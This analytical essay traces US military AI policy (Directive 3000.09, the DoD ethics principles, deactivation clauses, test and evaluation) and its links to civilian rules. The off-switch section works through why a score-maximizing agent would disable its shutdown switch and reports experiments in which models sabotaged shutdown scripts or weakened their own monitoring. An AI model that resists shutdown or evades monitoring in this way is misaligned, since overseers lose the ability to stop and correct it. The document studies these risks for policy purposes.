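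The reviewers could still approve the munition. They would ask whether it stays within its assigned area and time, and how it avoids vehicles that only resemble the target. The text does not specify how sure a commander must be that no school bus will enter the area, so the reviewers have to decide that by interpreting the word "appropriate".

Some weapons are hard to classify as either autonomous or semi-autonomous. Suppose an operator selects a column of trucks, but during the munition's 40-minute flight, a similar column of civilian trucks takes its place. The weapon may count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, yet its seeker determines which trucks it hits. Demand for such weapons is growing because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. A weapon that can continue without that link is more useful, but a person is then less able to correct it.

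### Targeting software that only recommends

Project Maven, which Google employees protested in 2018, led to the Maven Smart System, targeting and intelligence software from Palantir. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the system a formal program of record in March 2026, according to Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande's *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

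Software that recommends targets for a person to approve does not require senior review under the directive, whether or not it is part of a weapon system. The directive does not apply to software outside a weapon system, an exclusion that the 2023 version added explicitly. Software within a weapon system is exempt from the review because its tasks, such as identifying potential targets and pointing them out to operators, are ones the directive lists as semi-autonomous.

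The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but the average doesn't show how carefully people reviewed each one. Twenty-one teams working around the clock could have spent half an hour on every target, and planners may have prepared many of them before the war.

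One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. NOTUS likewise reported that a military label on the school came from data that was reportedly out of date. Palantir replies that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (September 2026), in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and reported not knowing what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web (June 2026), in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*

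The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Nobody has publicly established whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether the person who approved the strike saw a warning, or whether Claude was involved. If the old label was the cause, requiring a person's approval would not necessarily have helped, because the person and the software may have relied on the same record. The approver would have needed time and an independent source of information. The directive does not require a senior official to check whether approvers have either when the software is exempt from senior review.

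### Where civilian oversight rules came from

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The directive doesn't mention automation bias, but its interface rules otherwise resemble Article 14 in requiring that people understand the system, know its limits and have a way to turn it off.

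This resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Safety engineers have long used the same ideas, and European machinery rules from 1989 required emergency stop devices. The AI Act builds on that product-safety law. Its recitals cite ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019 but do not cite the Pentagon, and the act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

The 2019 guidelines do show one probable military influence, the term "human-on-the-loop", which they distinguish from "human-in-the-loop" oversight. Engineers in many fields use "human-in-the-loop", but "human-on-the-loop" is less common, and the US Air Force had used it in a 2009 plan for uncrewed aircraft. It probably reached the European experts through public debate about drones and autonomous weapons. It cannot have come from the directive, which doesn't contain it, and Article 14 doesn't contain it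 either.

An older civilian rule explains much of the European approach. In 1995 the EU's Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal traits, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. France had adopted a similar rule in 1978. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 kept the right and added a right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The French and 1995 laws predate the Pentagon's 2012 directive, and the 2016 regulation descends from the 1995 one. Given what these laws and the machinery rules already contained, little in Article 14 needs a Pentagon source to explain it.

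European law and the Pentagon's standard also differ in purpose. European law gives a right to human review to the person a decision affects, such as a loan applicant. The Pentagon's standard protects commanders' and operators' ability to direct a weapon, and it gives no such right to the people under attack.

European judges have also considered software that only recommends. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose automated scores helped banks decide on loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, so a bank employee's formal approval did not by itself exempt the score from the rule. The directive has no equivalent test for a targeting recommendation that an officer nearly always accepts.

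OMB's April 2025 memo on agency use of AI also covers AI recommendations. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety, even if a person makes the final decision. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability for such AI. The memo excludes national security systems, so it does not govern Maven. It draws most directly on civilian documents, including OMB's 2024 memo and a 2022 White House blueprint that called for human alternatives to automated systems.

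Civilian rules could also influence military policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems and asked the drafters to maximize its consistency with civilian rules such as the April 2025 memo, "to the extent appropriate".

### Company bans and the directive's direct descendants

AI companies' restrictions on weapons have a separate origin. In 2015 thousands of researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons after employees protested against Maven. Both positions were stricter than the directive, as was Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Any influence defense policy had on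 these bans came mostly from provoking opposition.

OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon differs in citing the directive by number and date. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, February 2026) quotes contract language that bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and that cites the January 2023 directive for its testing requirements. This is strong evidence that the directive influenced a commercial norm, since the company wrote the military's rule into a contract.

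The restriction may be weak, though. The directive requires human judgment but also allows officials to approve weapons that select their own targets. If no other rule requires human control over an approved weapon, this clause would not stop the Pentagon from using OpenAI's model to direct it. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the policies in force when it was signed, which would matter if the directive were later loosened.

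The directive has also influenced other governments' military policy. In November 2023 the State Department published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of nonbinding commitments that 58 states had endorsed by November 27, 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The declaration calls for "appropriate care" in using military AI and for senior officials to oversee high-consequence applications. Both provisions resemble the directive's language and almost certainly come from it, since the United States wrote the declaration. However, endorsement does not show that a state changed its practice, and the declaration creates no rules for civilian AI.

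Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would write the senior review and "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. That phrase is the most distinctive in the directive, so the committee very likely took it from there. The bill would make the norm harder for the Pentagon to undo, but the norm would still bind only the military.

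### The 2026 revision

NSPM-11, signed on June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum called for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it did not specify whether the human judgment standard should stay.

Much of the debate concerns the definition of an autonomous weapon. Bondar and Mande argue that the Pentagon still applies it mainly to drones and munitions, while the software that assigns targets to them increasingly makes the important decisions. They would count any "agent" as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or runs as software that commands one. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, Tan (2026) favors a more limited change, as the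 title indicates.

Bondar and Mande's definition would require senior review of fully automated command software before such software is common. It would have less effect on a system like Maven, as the Pentagon describes its use. If a person approves every target, the software does not engage targets without further intervention, so it remains semi-autonomous. To address the problem that press reports allege at Minab, the revised directive would need a test closer to OMB's, based on how heavily people rely on a recommendation.

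The Senate committee's bill would address part of this by requiring human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate an action, and records of the data and logic used to select targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses and prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. According to Liang, the House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion and less specific instructions. NOTUS noted that the Senate bill does not specify what human judgment would look like, so the central ambiguity from 2012 would become law.

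Lawmakers disagree about pace. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned that removing people from decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, expected any policy to be outdated within six months. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried about changes to the directive because he trusted that the military wants reliable weapons. But he thought it would be useful for Congress to put human decisions about force into law.

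### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the directive was under revision, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command to use the weapons the directive governs. Vincent (2026) reported on September 30, in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, that it would have "service-like authorities" and would combine purchasing with operations. The team preparing the command, Project Agincourt, aims for initial operational capability by October 1, 2027, and plans to send the president a nominee for commander by January 7, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

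The command needs legislation, and the Senate committee's bill would require a similar command for robotics and autonomous systems. If Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the team's November 30 memo.

The 2023 directive would bind the new command like the rest of the department. Hegseth wants operators, engineers and entrepreneurs to adapt weapons in rapid cycles, but unless an exemption applies, the directive requires new senior approvals when an autonomous weapon's algorithms or targets change substantially. Officials could keep the cycles short by building weapons that people direct, by obtaining broad approvals in advance, or by reading "substantially" narrowly. The last two would formally keep the human judgment standard but reduce how often senior officials check whether a weapon meets it.

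## The five ethical principles and the power to switch a system off

Directive 3000.09 was of little use to a tax office or a hospital, but the five ethical principles that Secretary Esper adopted in February 2020 extend well beyond weapons. The department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, explained that they apply to both combat and noncombat AI, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. The title of the Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) therefore suggests too narrow a scope. The principles also govern software that schedules repairs or ranks officers for promotion, and civilian organizations use similar software. A civilian agency could have adopted the principles almost unchanged, though it could also have found most of their content elsewhere.

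### What each principle requires

The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* (2019) is a short report with the wording the board proposed to the Pentagon. A much longer supporting document with the same title contains the reasoning behind each principle.

In the text Esper adopted, "responsible" means that the department's personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. The phrase adapts the standard in Directive 3000.09, which the board cited as a precedent. The board divided responsibility into three layers. Designers, buyers and testers are responsible for a system before anyone uses it, and commanders and operators are responsible for what they do with it in combat. After the fighting, military justice deals with individual violations, and the United States answers as a country under international law. The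 board cited a 2016 paper for this scheme, written by Heather Roff, its own outside expert, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, the organization that promotes "meaningful human control". Campaigners therefore had some influence on how the Pentagon's advisers thought about responsibility, even though the board kept the directive's word "appropriate".

"Equitable" means that the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. The word "unintended" matters because the board considered some bias desirable, such as a targeting system's bias toward hitting enemy combatants and sparing civilians. The board also avoided the more common word "fair", reasoning that the military does not want fair fights. It expected the principle to matter most outside combat, for instance if software trained on past promotions repeated old prejudices when recommending officers for promotion.

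"Traceable" means that relevant personnel have an "appropriate understanding" of a system's technology, development and operation, and that auditors can examine its methods, data sources and documentation. The board suggested keeping logs of who used a system and for what purpose. It also recommended datasheets, which record how and why a dataset was collected. Civilian researchers had invented datasheets, and Microsoft, Google and IBM were already running related pilot projects.

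"Reliable" means that an AI system has explicit, well-defined uses and that the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. For example, a tool that has passed its tests for scheduling truck repairs would need separate testing for scheduling aircraft repairs.

"Governable" means that a system fulfills its intended functions and can "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and that the department can disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. This principle is the closest to alignment because it deals with a system that acts against its users' wishes.

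### The Pentagon's edits to the board's draft

In its announcement, the department described the adopted principles as based on the board's recommendations but did not explain the edits, some of which changed the meaning.

| Principle | Board's draft, October 2019 | Adopted text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" are responsible for development, deployment, use "and outcomes" | "DOD personnel" are responsible for development, deployment and use |
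| Equitable | "Avoid" unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | "Minimize" unintended bias |
| Traceable | "Technical experts" understand the systems | "Relevant personnel" understand them |
| Reliable | Tests of safety, security and "robustness" within a "domain of use" | Tests of safety, security and "effectiveness" within defined uses |
| Governable | "Human or automated" shutdown of systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Ability to shut down systems that show "unintended behavior" |

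The department replaced the board's "should" with "will", which turned goals into commitments, but it also loosened some of those commitments. If an officer took every reasonable precaution and a system still misidentified a vehicle, the officer would have been responsible for that outcome under the draft. The adopted wording covers only the decision to use the system and the care that went into it.

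Other edits broadened the principles. The draft traceability principle concerned technical experts and the general state of the department's engineering, while the adopted text applies to each AI capability and to anyone relevant, presumably including the operator. On bias, the adopted text replaced "avoid" with "minimize", which is a lower standard, but it also covers bias that harms no one.

The change from "robustness" to "effectiveness" probably matters most for engineers. A robust system keeps working when conditions change or an adversary interferes, while an effective one only has to do its job under the conditions its users have defined. An image classifier that recognizes tanks in clear weather but fails in fog could pass as effective if its defined use is clear weather, even though an enemy could evade it by waiting for fog.

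### Fifteen months of consultation

The board held expert roundtables at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford between January and April 2019. It planned a public session alongside each roundtable but had to cancel the public one at Harvard because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the legally required notice. The public submitted almost 200 pages of comments. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials scrutinized the draft, and a working group drawn from about 25 defense organizations met monthly.

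Participants included critics of military AI and specialists in AI safety. Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Neil Davison, a policy adviser in the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross, both attended. Michael Klare, who later attributed the study to the Pentagon's fear of more refusals like Google's, also attended, so he had some direct knowledge of the process. Another participant was Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic. The board's supporting document cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Amodei co-wrote, on systems that go wrong in conditions unlike their training. The board noted that participants did not necessarily endorse the result.

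The board's short report acknowledged that the Pentagon was "not the first organization" to see a need for AI ethics principles, though it complained that many existing lists had "generated more questions than answers" about the limits on using AI. The board and its staff had surveyed these lists before drafting, and an appendix names texts from the OECD, the European Commission, several national governments, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM and the group behind the Asilomar principles. The board claimed to be first only among armed forces, saying that no other military had published its own approach to ethical AI.

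The same appendix cites a 2019 survey of AI ethics guidelines by researchers at ETH Zurich, who found broad agreement on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but much disagreement about what each means. Anyone who drafted a list in 2020 was therefore likely to choose similar headings, whether or not they had read the Pentagon's.

### What the OECD text already explains

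The table compares the five principles with three civilian texts: the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), and the characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's risk management framework, *AI RMF 1.0* (2023).

| Pentagon, February 2020 | OECD, May 2019 | Executive Order 13960, December 2020 | NIST, January 2023 |
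|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Accountability of everyone who develops or operates AI | Clearly defined human roles; accountable agencies | Accountable and transparent |
| Equitable | Fairness, equality and non-discrimination | No principle on bias; respect for civil rights | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Traceable | Traceable datasets, processes and decisions | Documented and traceable; understandable to experts and users | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
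| Reliable | Robust, secure and safe throughout the life cycle | Accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Governable | "Capacity for human determination", but no shutdown clause | Mechanisms to deactivate a system, under regular monitoring | Safe; a separate deactivation clause |
| No equivalent | Inclusive growth; privacy; a way for people to challenge results | Disclosure to Congress and the public; benefits that significantly outweigh risks; privacy | Privacy-enhanced |

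The earlier OECD text already called for accountability, fairness, traceability and safety throughout a system's life, so finding those ideas in a later civilian text is not evidence of military influence. The military borrowed traceability from the civilian side, and the board noted that it chose the word "traceable" to align with the OECD principles.

The executive order also differs from the Pentagon's list in having no principle on bias, though it could have reused one short sentence from the list. It adds a duty to disclose information to Congress and the public, which none of the five principles requires.

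Apart from the OECD's content, the order and the Pentagon's text have a few things in common. Both tie reliability to particular uses, which in the order are those that developers trained the system for. Both require the people who work with AI to understand it, whereas the OECD was more concerned with the people AI affects. These similarities are weak evidence, since engineers in many fields limit a product to its tested uses and research on explainable AI was already widespread. The deactivation clause is stronger evidence because its wording is less common.

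### Advice to borrow from NIST

In 2022 Emelia Probasco of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compared the Pentagon's five principles with the August draft of a framework from NIST, a civilian agency. She recommended that the Pentagon adopt most of NIST's vocabulary. She thought that engineers, program managers and commanders needed common terms, and that some of the Pentagon's terms combined properties that engineers have to test separately.

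Probasco's main example was "reliable." The Pentagon uses the word to cover safety, security and effectiveness, while NIST used "reliability" only for performing without failure for a set period under set conditions. Probasco described software that correctly recognizes mobile missile carriers 99.99 percent of the time when new but could slip to 98 percent in service and begin mistaking buses for them. Over 10,000 images, errors would rise from one to 200. An average from the original tests would not reveal the decline.

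She also preferred NIST's "managing bias" to "equitable", because bias needs attention after deployment too. For example, a system tuned to recognize the camouflage of one region may need adjusting in another. She wanted the department to take accuracy, robustness, transparency, explainability, interpretability and privacy from NIST and add them to its list. The department's own advisory board had included robustness in its draft, but the Pentagon had removed it two years earlier.

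Probasco would have kept "responsible" and "traceable" as military terms. The Defense Department has authority over the people who develop its systems and the people who use them, and it can order both groups to understand what they are working with, whereas NIST can only advise.

Her proposal to replace "governable" with NIST's "safe" is less convincing. The Pentagon's principle requires the ability to shut a system down, while NIST's draft mentioned it as one of several common approaches to safety, alongside simulation, testing and monitoring. A program manager who only had to show that a system was "safe" could rely on the other approaches and leave out the off switch. The department kept all five of its terms when it reprinted them in Directive 3000.09 in January 2023.

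### One clause in four texts

The table shows how the deactivation clause changed between 2019 and 2023. Its wording for NIST's clause, MANAGE 2.4, comes from Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*.

| Text | What someone must be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Board's draft, October 2019 | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" |
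| Pentagon principles, February 2020 | "disengage or deactivate" | "unintended behavior" |
| Executive Order 13960, December 2020 | "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" | "performance or outcomes that are inconsistent with their intended use or this order" |
| NIST's MANAGE 2.4, January 2023 | "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" | "performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use" |

NIST almost certainly took its clause from the executive order. Both use the same three verbs in the same sequence and describe the trigger in nearly the same way, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. NIST's staff had also consulted the order. CSET reproduces a table in which NIST matched its draft characteristics to the order, the OECD principles and the proposed EU AI Act. The table does not include the Pentagon's principles, so Probasco matched those to NIST's list herself.

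The order's drafters probably took their clause from the Pentagon, though this is less certain. They cited the Pentagon's principles by name and date. Their clause uses "disengage" and "deactivate" in the Pentagon's sequence, and all four texts refer to systems that "demonstrate" the unwanted behavior. The OECD's 2019 text cannot be the source, because the OECD added a provision on overriding and decommissioning harmful systems only in 2024. "Disengage" is also an odd word for civilian offices. People disengage an autopilot or a weapon, but officials would normally stop using software for the tasks the order gives as examples, such as combating fraud and reviewing solicitations.

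The idea of a shutdown provision was also available from civilian sources. In October 2018 a coalition of civil society groups published the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, which require an institution to terminate a system that people can no longer control. In its 2019 guidelines, the EU expert group asked developers whether they had provided a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. Without the Pentagon, the order might still have included a shutdown provision, but probably in different words. The Pentagon therefore very likely influenced the wording of a civilian norm and, through the order, NIST's framework. The evidence that it influenced the substance is much weaker.

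The civilian drafters also improved the clause. The Pentagon's version applies to unintended behavior, so it would not clearly cover a fraud detector that works as intended but violates people's civil rights. The executive order's version would cover it, because it applies to outcomes inconsistent with the order, which requires respect for civil rights. NIST had to drop the reference to the order because its framework is voluntary and meant for private companies, but it added that organizations should assign responsibility for the decision to switch a system off. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* lists one of NIST's suggested actions for this clause, applying protocols and metrics when deciding whether to bypass or deactivate a system.

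### A civilian framework in a defense bill

Congress used the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021, to order NIST to write its framework. Although the provision is in a defense act, its history suggests that the framework has a civilian origin. The provision belongs to a part of the act called the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, and leaders of the House science committee had introduced a bill of that name in March 2020. The same committee had reported the Computer Security Act in 1987.

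The provision gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework with public and private organizations, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. It did not name the Pentagon as a partner. Congress also listed aspects of trustworthiness for NIST to define, such as explainability, transparency, privacy, robustness and fairness. The list does not include "traceable" or "governable", the Pentagon's more distinctive terms.

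Lawmakers attach unrelated measures to the annual defense bill because it has passed every year for about six decades, while most separate bills never reach a vote. The Advancing American AI Act, which covers how civilian agencies buy and use AI, passed as part of the defense act for fiscal year 2023. The AI in Government Act of 2020, a similar civilian measure, passed in a general spending package. Passage in a defense bill doesn't show that the defense committees shaped a measure's ideas about AI, just as passage in a spending package doesn't show that the appropriations committees did.

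The choice of bill may still have mattered, because a separate NIST bill might have stalled, delaying or preventing the framework. Defense legislation would then have affected the timing of a civilian norm, but this would not show that a defense norm had changed its content. A draft of the NIST provision that changed after the Pentagon or an armed services committee commented on it would be better evidence of that.

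The people involved provide a more plausible connection. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defense act for fiscal year 2019 to advise Congress and the president. Eric Schmidt chaired both the 15-member commission and the Defense Innovation Board at the same time. Commission representatives sat in the Pentagon working group that assisted the board. The board also consulted three of Schmidt's fellow commissioners: Robert Work, the vice chair and a former deputy secretary of defense; Jason Matheny, who then directed CSET; and William Mark of the research institute SRI. Congress included several of the commission's recommendations in the 2021 act.

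These overlaps gave the board's ideas a way to reach Congress, but they don't prove that those ideas determined what Congress told NIST to do. Some of the ideas that Schmidt and Mark brought to both bodies may also have come from civilian work, since Schmidt had run Google and Mark directed computing research at SRI. The commission's final report cannot have prompted the order to NIST, because the report came out in March 2021, two months after the act became law.

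### What the switch depends on

The power to deactivate a system helps only if someone notices the misbehavior in time, the system does not interfere, and stopping is safer than continuing. The Pentagon's clause guarantees none of these.

Problems are harder to notice when a system acts quickly. An agent that changes a record every tenth of a second will make 6,000 changes between checks if its supervisor looks every ten minutes. The board accepted that people cannot supervise every action, and recommended that systems detect when they have moved outside their intended uses and then halt or ask for guidance. It also pointed to the circuit breakers that stop stock trading when prices reach a set threshold. The adopted principle keeps part of this by requiring an ability to detect unintended consequences. But automated detection works only for problems that designers have thought to measure.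 If an agent closes repair requests without anyone making the repairs, its figures will look excellent and nobody will switch it off.

Alignment researchers have concentrated on the possibility that a system will interfere with its off switch. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for finishing a task and nothing if an operator stops it, and the chance of a stop is 20 percent. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it earns 0.8 × 100 = 80 points on average. If it disables the switch and loses one point for doing so, it earns 99. An agent that maximizes its average score will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death.

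*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, introduced the term "corrigible" for an agent that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down, despite incentives to resist. Such an agent also does not deceive or manipulate its creators, repairs a broken off switch or at least reports it, and preserves these properties in any new agent it builds. The Pentagon's clause covers only the ability to shut a system down.

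One proposed remedy is to compensate the agent for being stopped. If it earns 100 points whether it finishes the task or an operator stops it, and disabling the switch loses it one point, it has no reason to disable the switch. But it also has no reason to protect the switch, and would not give up even one point to repair it if it broke. Soares and colleagues concluded that this approach did not achieve everything they meant by corrigibility.

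Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) and made the agent uncertain about what people want. Let U be the value to people of an action the agent is considering. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that U is +10 and a 40 percent chance that it is −10. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide.

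- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Proposing the action to someone who blocks it only when it is harmful is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

If a person allows an action only when its value U is positive, letting them decide is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the expected value of acting without asking or of switching off. An agent that is unsure whether U is positive therefore gains by leaving the person in control of the switch. The result weakens if the agent is sure of itself or the person makes mistakes. If the agent is certain that U is +10 and the person wrongly blocks one good action in ten, deferring is worth 9 and acting is worth 10. A confident agent would then bypass the switch, even if its confidence was misplaced.

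The board cited a third line of research, Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which deals with what a system learns from interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or carry them in from outside. A person shuts it down and brings it inside whenever it rains, so it may learn to avoid outdoor work. They proved that some standard learning methods already avoid this bias and that another needs only a small change to do so. Their result does not stop a capable system from working out that an operator is an obstacle.

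The board wrote that concerns about AI "learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable". It discussed requiring that the department be able to disable every AI system completely, but decided against it because the military already uses weapons that nobody can call back after a certain point, and the board did not want to hold AI to a higher standard.

Researchers have since observed interference in experiments. In tests that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2025, AI models worked through simple math problems until they received a notice that a script would shut down their computer. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, although it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then studied similar behavior in Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that it disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over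 the task. Confusion between two instructions therefore explains the behavior better than a drive to survive. But a system that ignores the switch because of a badly worded instruction is just as hard for an operator to stop. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

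Even a switch that works can be dangerous to use. If a crew turns off the Phalanx gun during a missile attack, the ship loses its last defense. A drone that stops in flight may fall on a town. A civilian agency that deactivates its benefits software needs another way to pay benefits, which is one reason the executive order's additional verb, "supersede", is useful. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) goes further, calling for systems that can "fail safely" when pushed beyond their limits, measurements of how quickly people respond to failures, and procedures to retire systems without creating new risks. The Pentagon's advisers had recommended similar engineering for graceful failure, but the adopted principle does not mention it, so an office could arguably comply by installing only a power switch.

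The military also faces the risk that an enemy could disable many systems at once by forging the shutdown command or provoking behavior that triggers an automatic stop. Designers can reduce this risk by restricting who may send the command and requiring authentication, but every added check delays a legitimate operator who needs to stop a system quickly. Civilian agencies face the same trade-off with hackers, and none of the four clauses addresses it.

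## Test and evaluation

The principle of reliability commits the Pentagon to testing its AI, and an off switch is useful only if testing or monitoring reveals that something is wrong. The Pentagon's test and evaluation (T&E) system, which measures equipment against stated requirements before and after the military fields it, is decades older than its AI policy. T&E works well for a machine with a defined job, but it reveals much less about a general-purpose AI model and almost nothing about a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

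### How the military tests a weapon

Testing begins with requirements, which are written statements of what a system must do and under what conditions. For example, a target recognizer might be required to identify 95 percent of tanks at three kilometers, by day and by night. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. A recognizer that meets this requirement would pass verification but fail validation if crews had to fire from five kilometers.

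GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes three types of military test:

- Contractors and the government carry out developmental tests, which give feedback on a design before initial production or deployment.
- The government alone carries out operational tests, which measure whether a system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions, before full-rate production or deployment.
- The government also carries out live-fire tests, which measure how well a system configured for combat survives attack and how lethal it is.

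The military services run most of these tests, and two Pentagon offices oversee them. The under secretary for research and engineering sets policy for developmental testing. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), heads a separate office for operational and live-fire testing. Congress created that office in 1983 because it wanted a tester independent of the officials whose careers depended on a weapon's success. The president appoints the director, who reports directly to the secretary of defense and to Congress. By law, the director must approve the operational test plans of major acquisition programs. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled an antiaircraft gun, the Sergeant York, after operational tests showed only marginal improvement over existing defenses.

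DOT&E's influence comes largely from publicity. The press and Congress pay attention to its annual report. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, William LaPlante, a former under secretary for acquisition, said this attention makes everyone more accountable. He also said the Air Force's own testers might lack the "clout" to get a problem fixed.

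### What the Pentagon added for AI

Directive 3000.09 applied this system to autonomy in 2012. It requires verification, validation and realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. After a software change, testers must check that safety features still work, using automated tools where feasible. This check, called regression testing, matters for AI because retraining a model to recognize a new vehicle can make it worse at recognizing an old one.

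The JAIC divided AI testing into four levels. Testers first measure the algorithm on data it has not seen in training. They then examine how people work with it, how it functions inside a larger system, and how the whole system performs in an operational test. An image recognizer might score 98 percent on stored images and still fail at the second level because its alerts cover the part of the screen the gunner needs. The CDAO later published similar test frameworks.

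The Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI)* (2022), a two-page fact sheet, lists a further commitment, made in a May 2021 memo, to establish a test framework that combines real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and user feedback. These additions extend testing past delivery, when the data a system receives may begin to differ from its test data.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, published guidelines for its vendors and program managers in November 2021. They consist largely of questions for the planning, development and deployment phases. Before building, a team has to define the task, choose numerical measures of success, and set a baseline to compare the AI against. It also has to identify who could be harmed and how to return to an earlier version if the system fails. During deployment, the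 team keeps checking whether the task and the data still match the original plan. Unlike a bare commitment to be "reliable", these questions could change a vendor's product, because a vendor that cannot name a baseline has nothing to measure its product against.

The CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit of November 2023 turned such questions into an online assessment used throughout a project's life. A team identifies which ethical issues apply, converts them into requirements, evaluates its progress, keeps records and monitors the finished system. The toolkit is voluntary, and GAO notes that the department's T&E guidance, unlike its policies, is generally not binding. The test office gave some AI testing a stronger basis in December 2024, when it issued a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

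### Three hundred trials without a failure

Suppose a target recognizer passes 300 trials in a row. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because a system that fails rarely can pass by luck. If the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of passing all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Testers who want 95 percent confidence look for the failure rate at which such a run would have only a 5 percent chance:

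(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can state with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 percent, which still allows for up to 100 mistakes in 10,000 uses. When there are no failures, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

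The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. That assumption may not hold if, for example, the testers ran 270 trials in clear weather, 30 in fog and none in snow.

| Condition | Trials, all passed | Highest failure rate consistent with the tests, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 270 | 1.1% |
| Fog | 30 | 9.5% |
| Snow | 0 | 100% |

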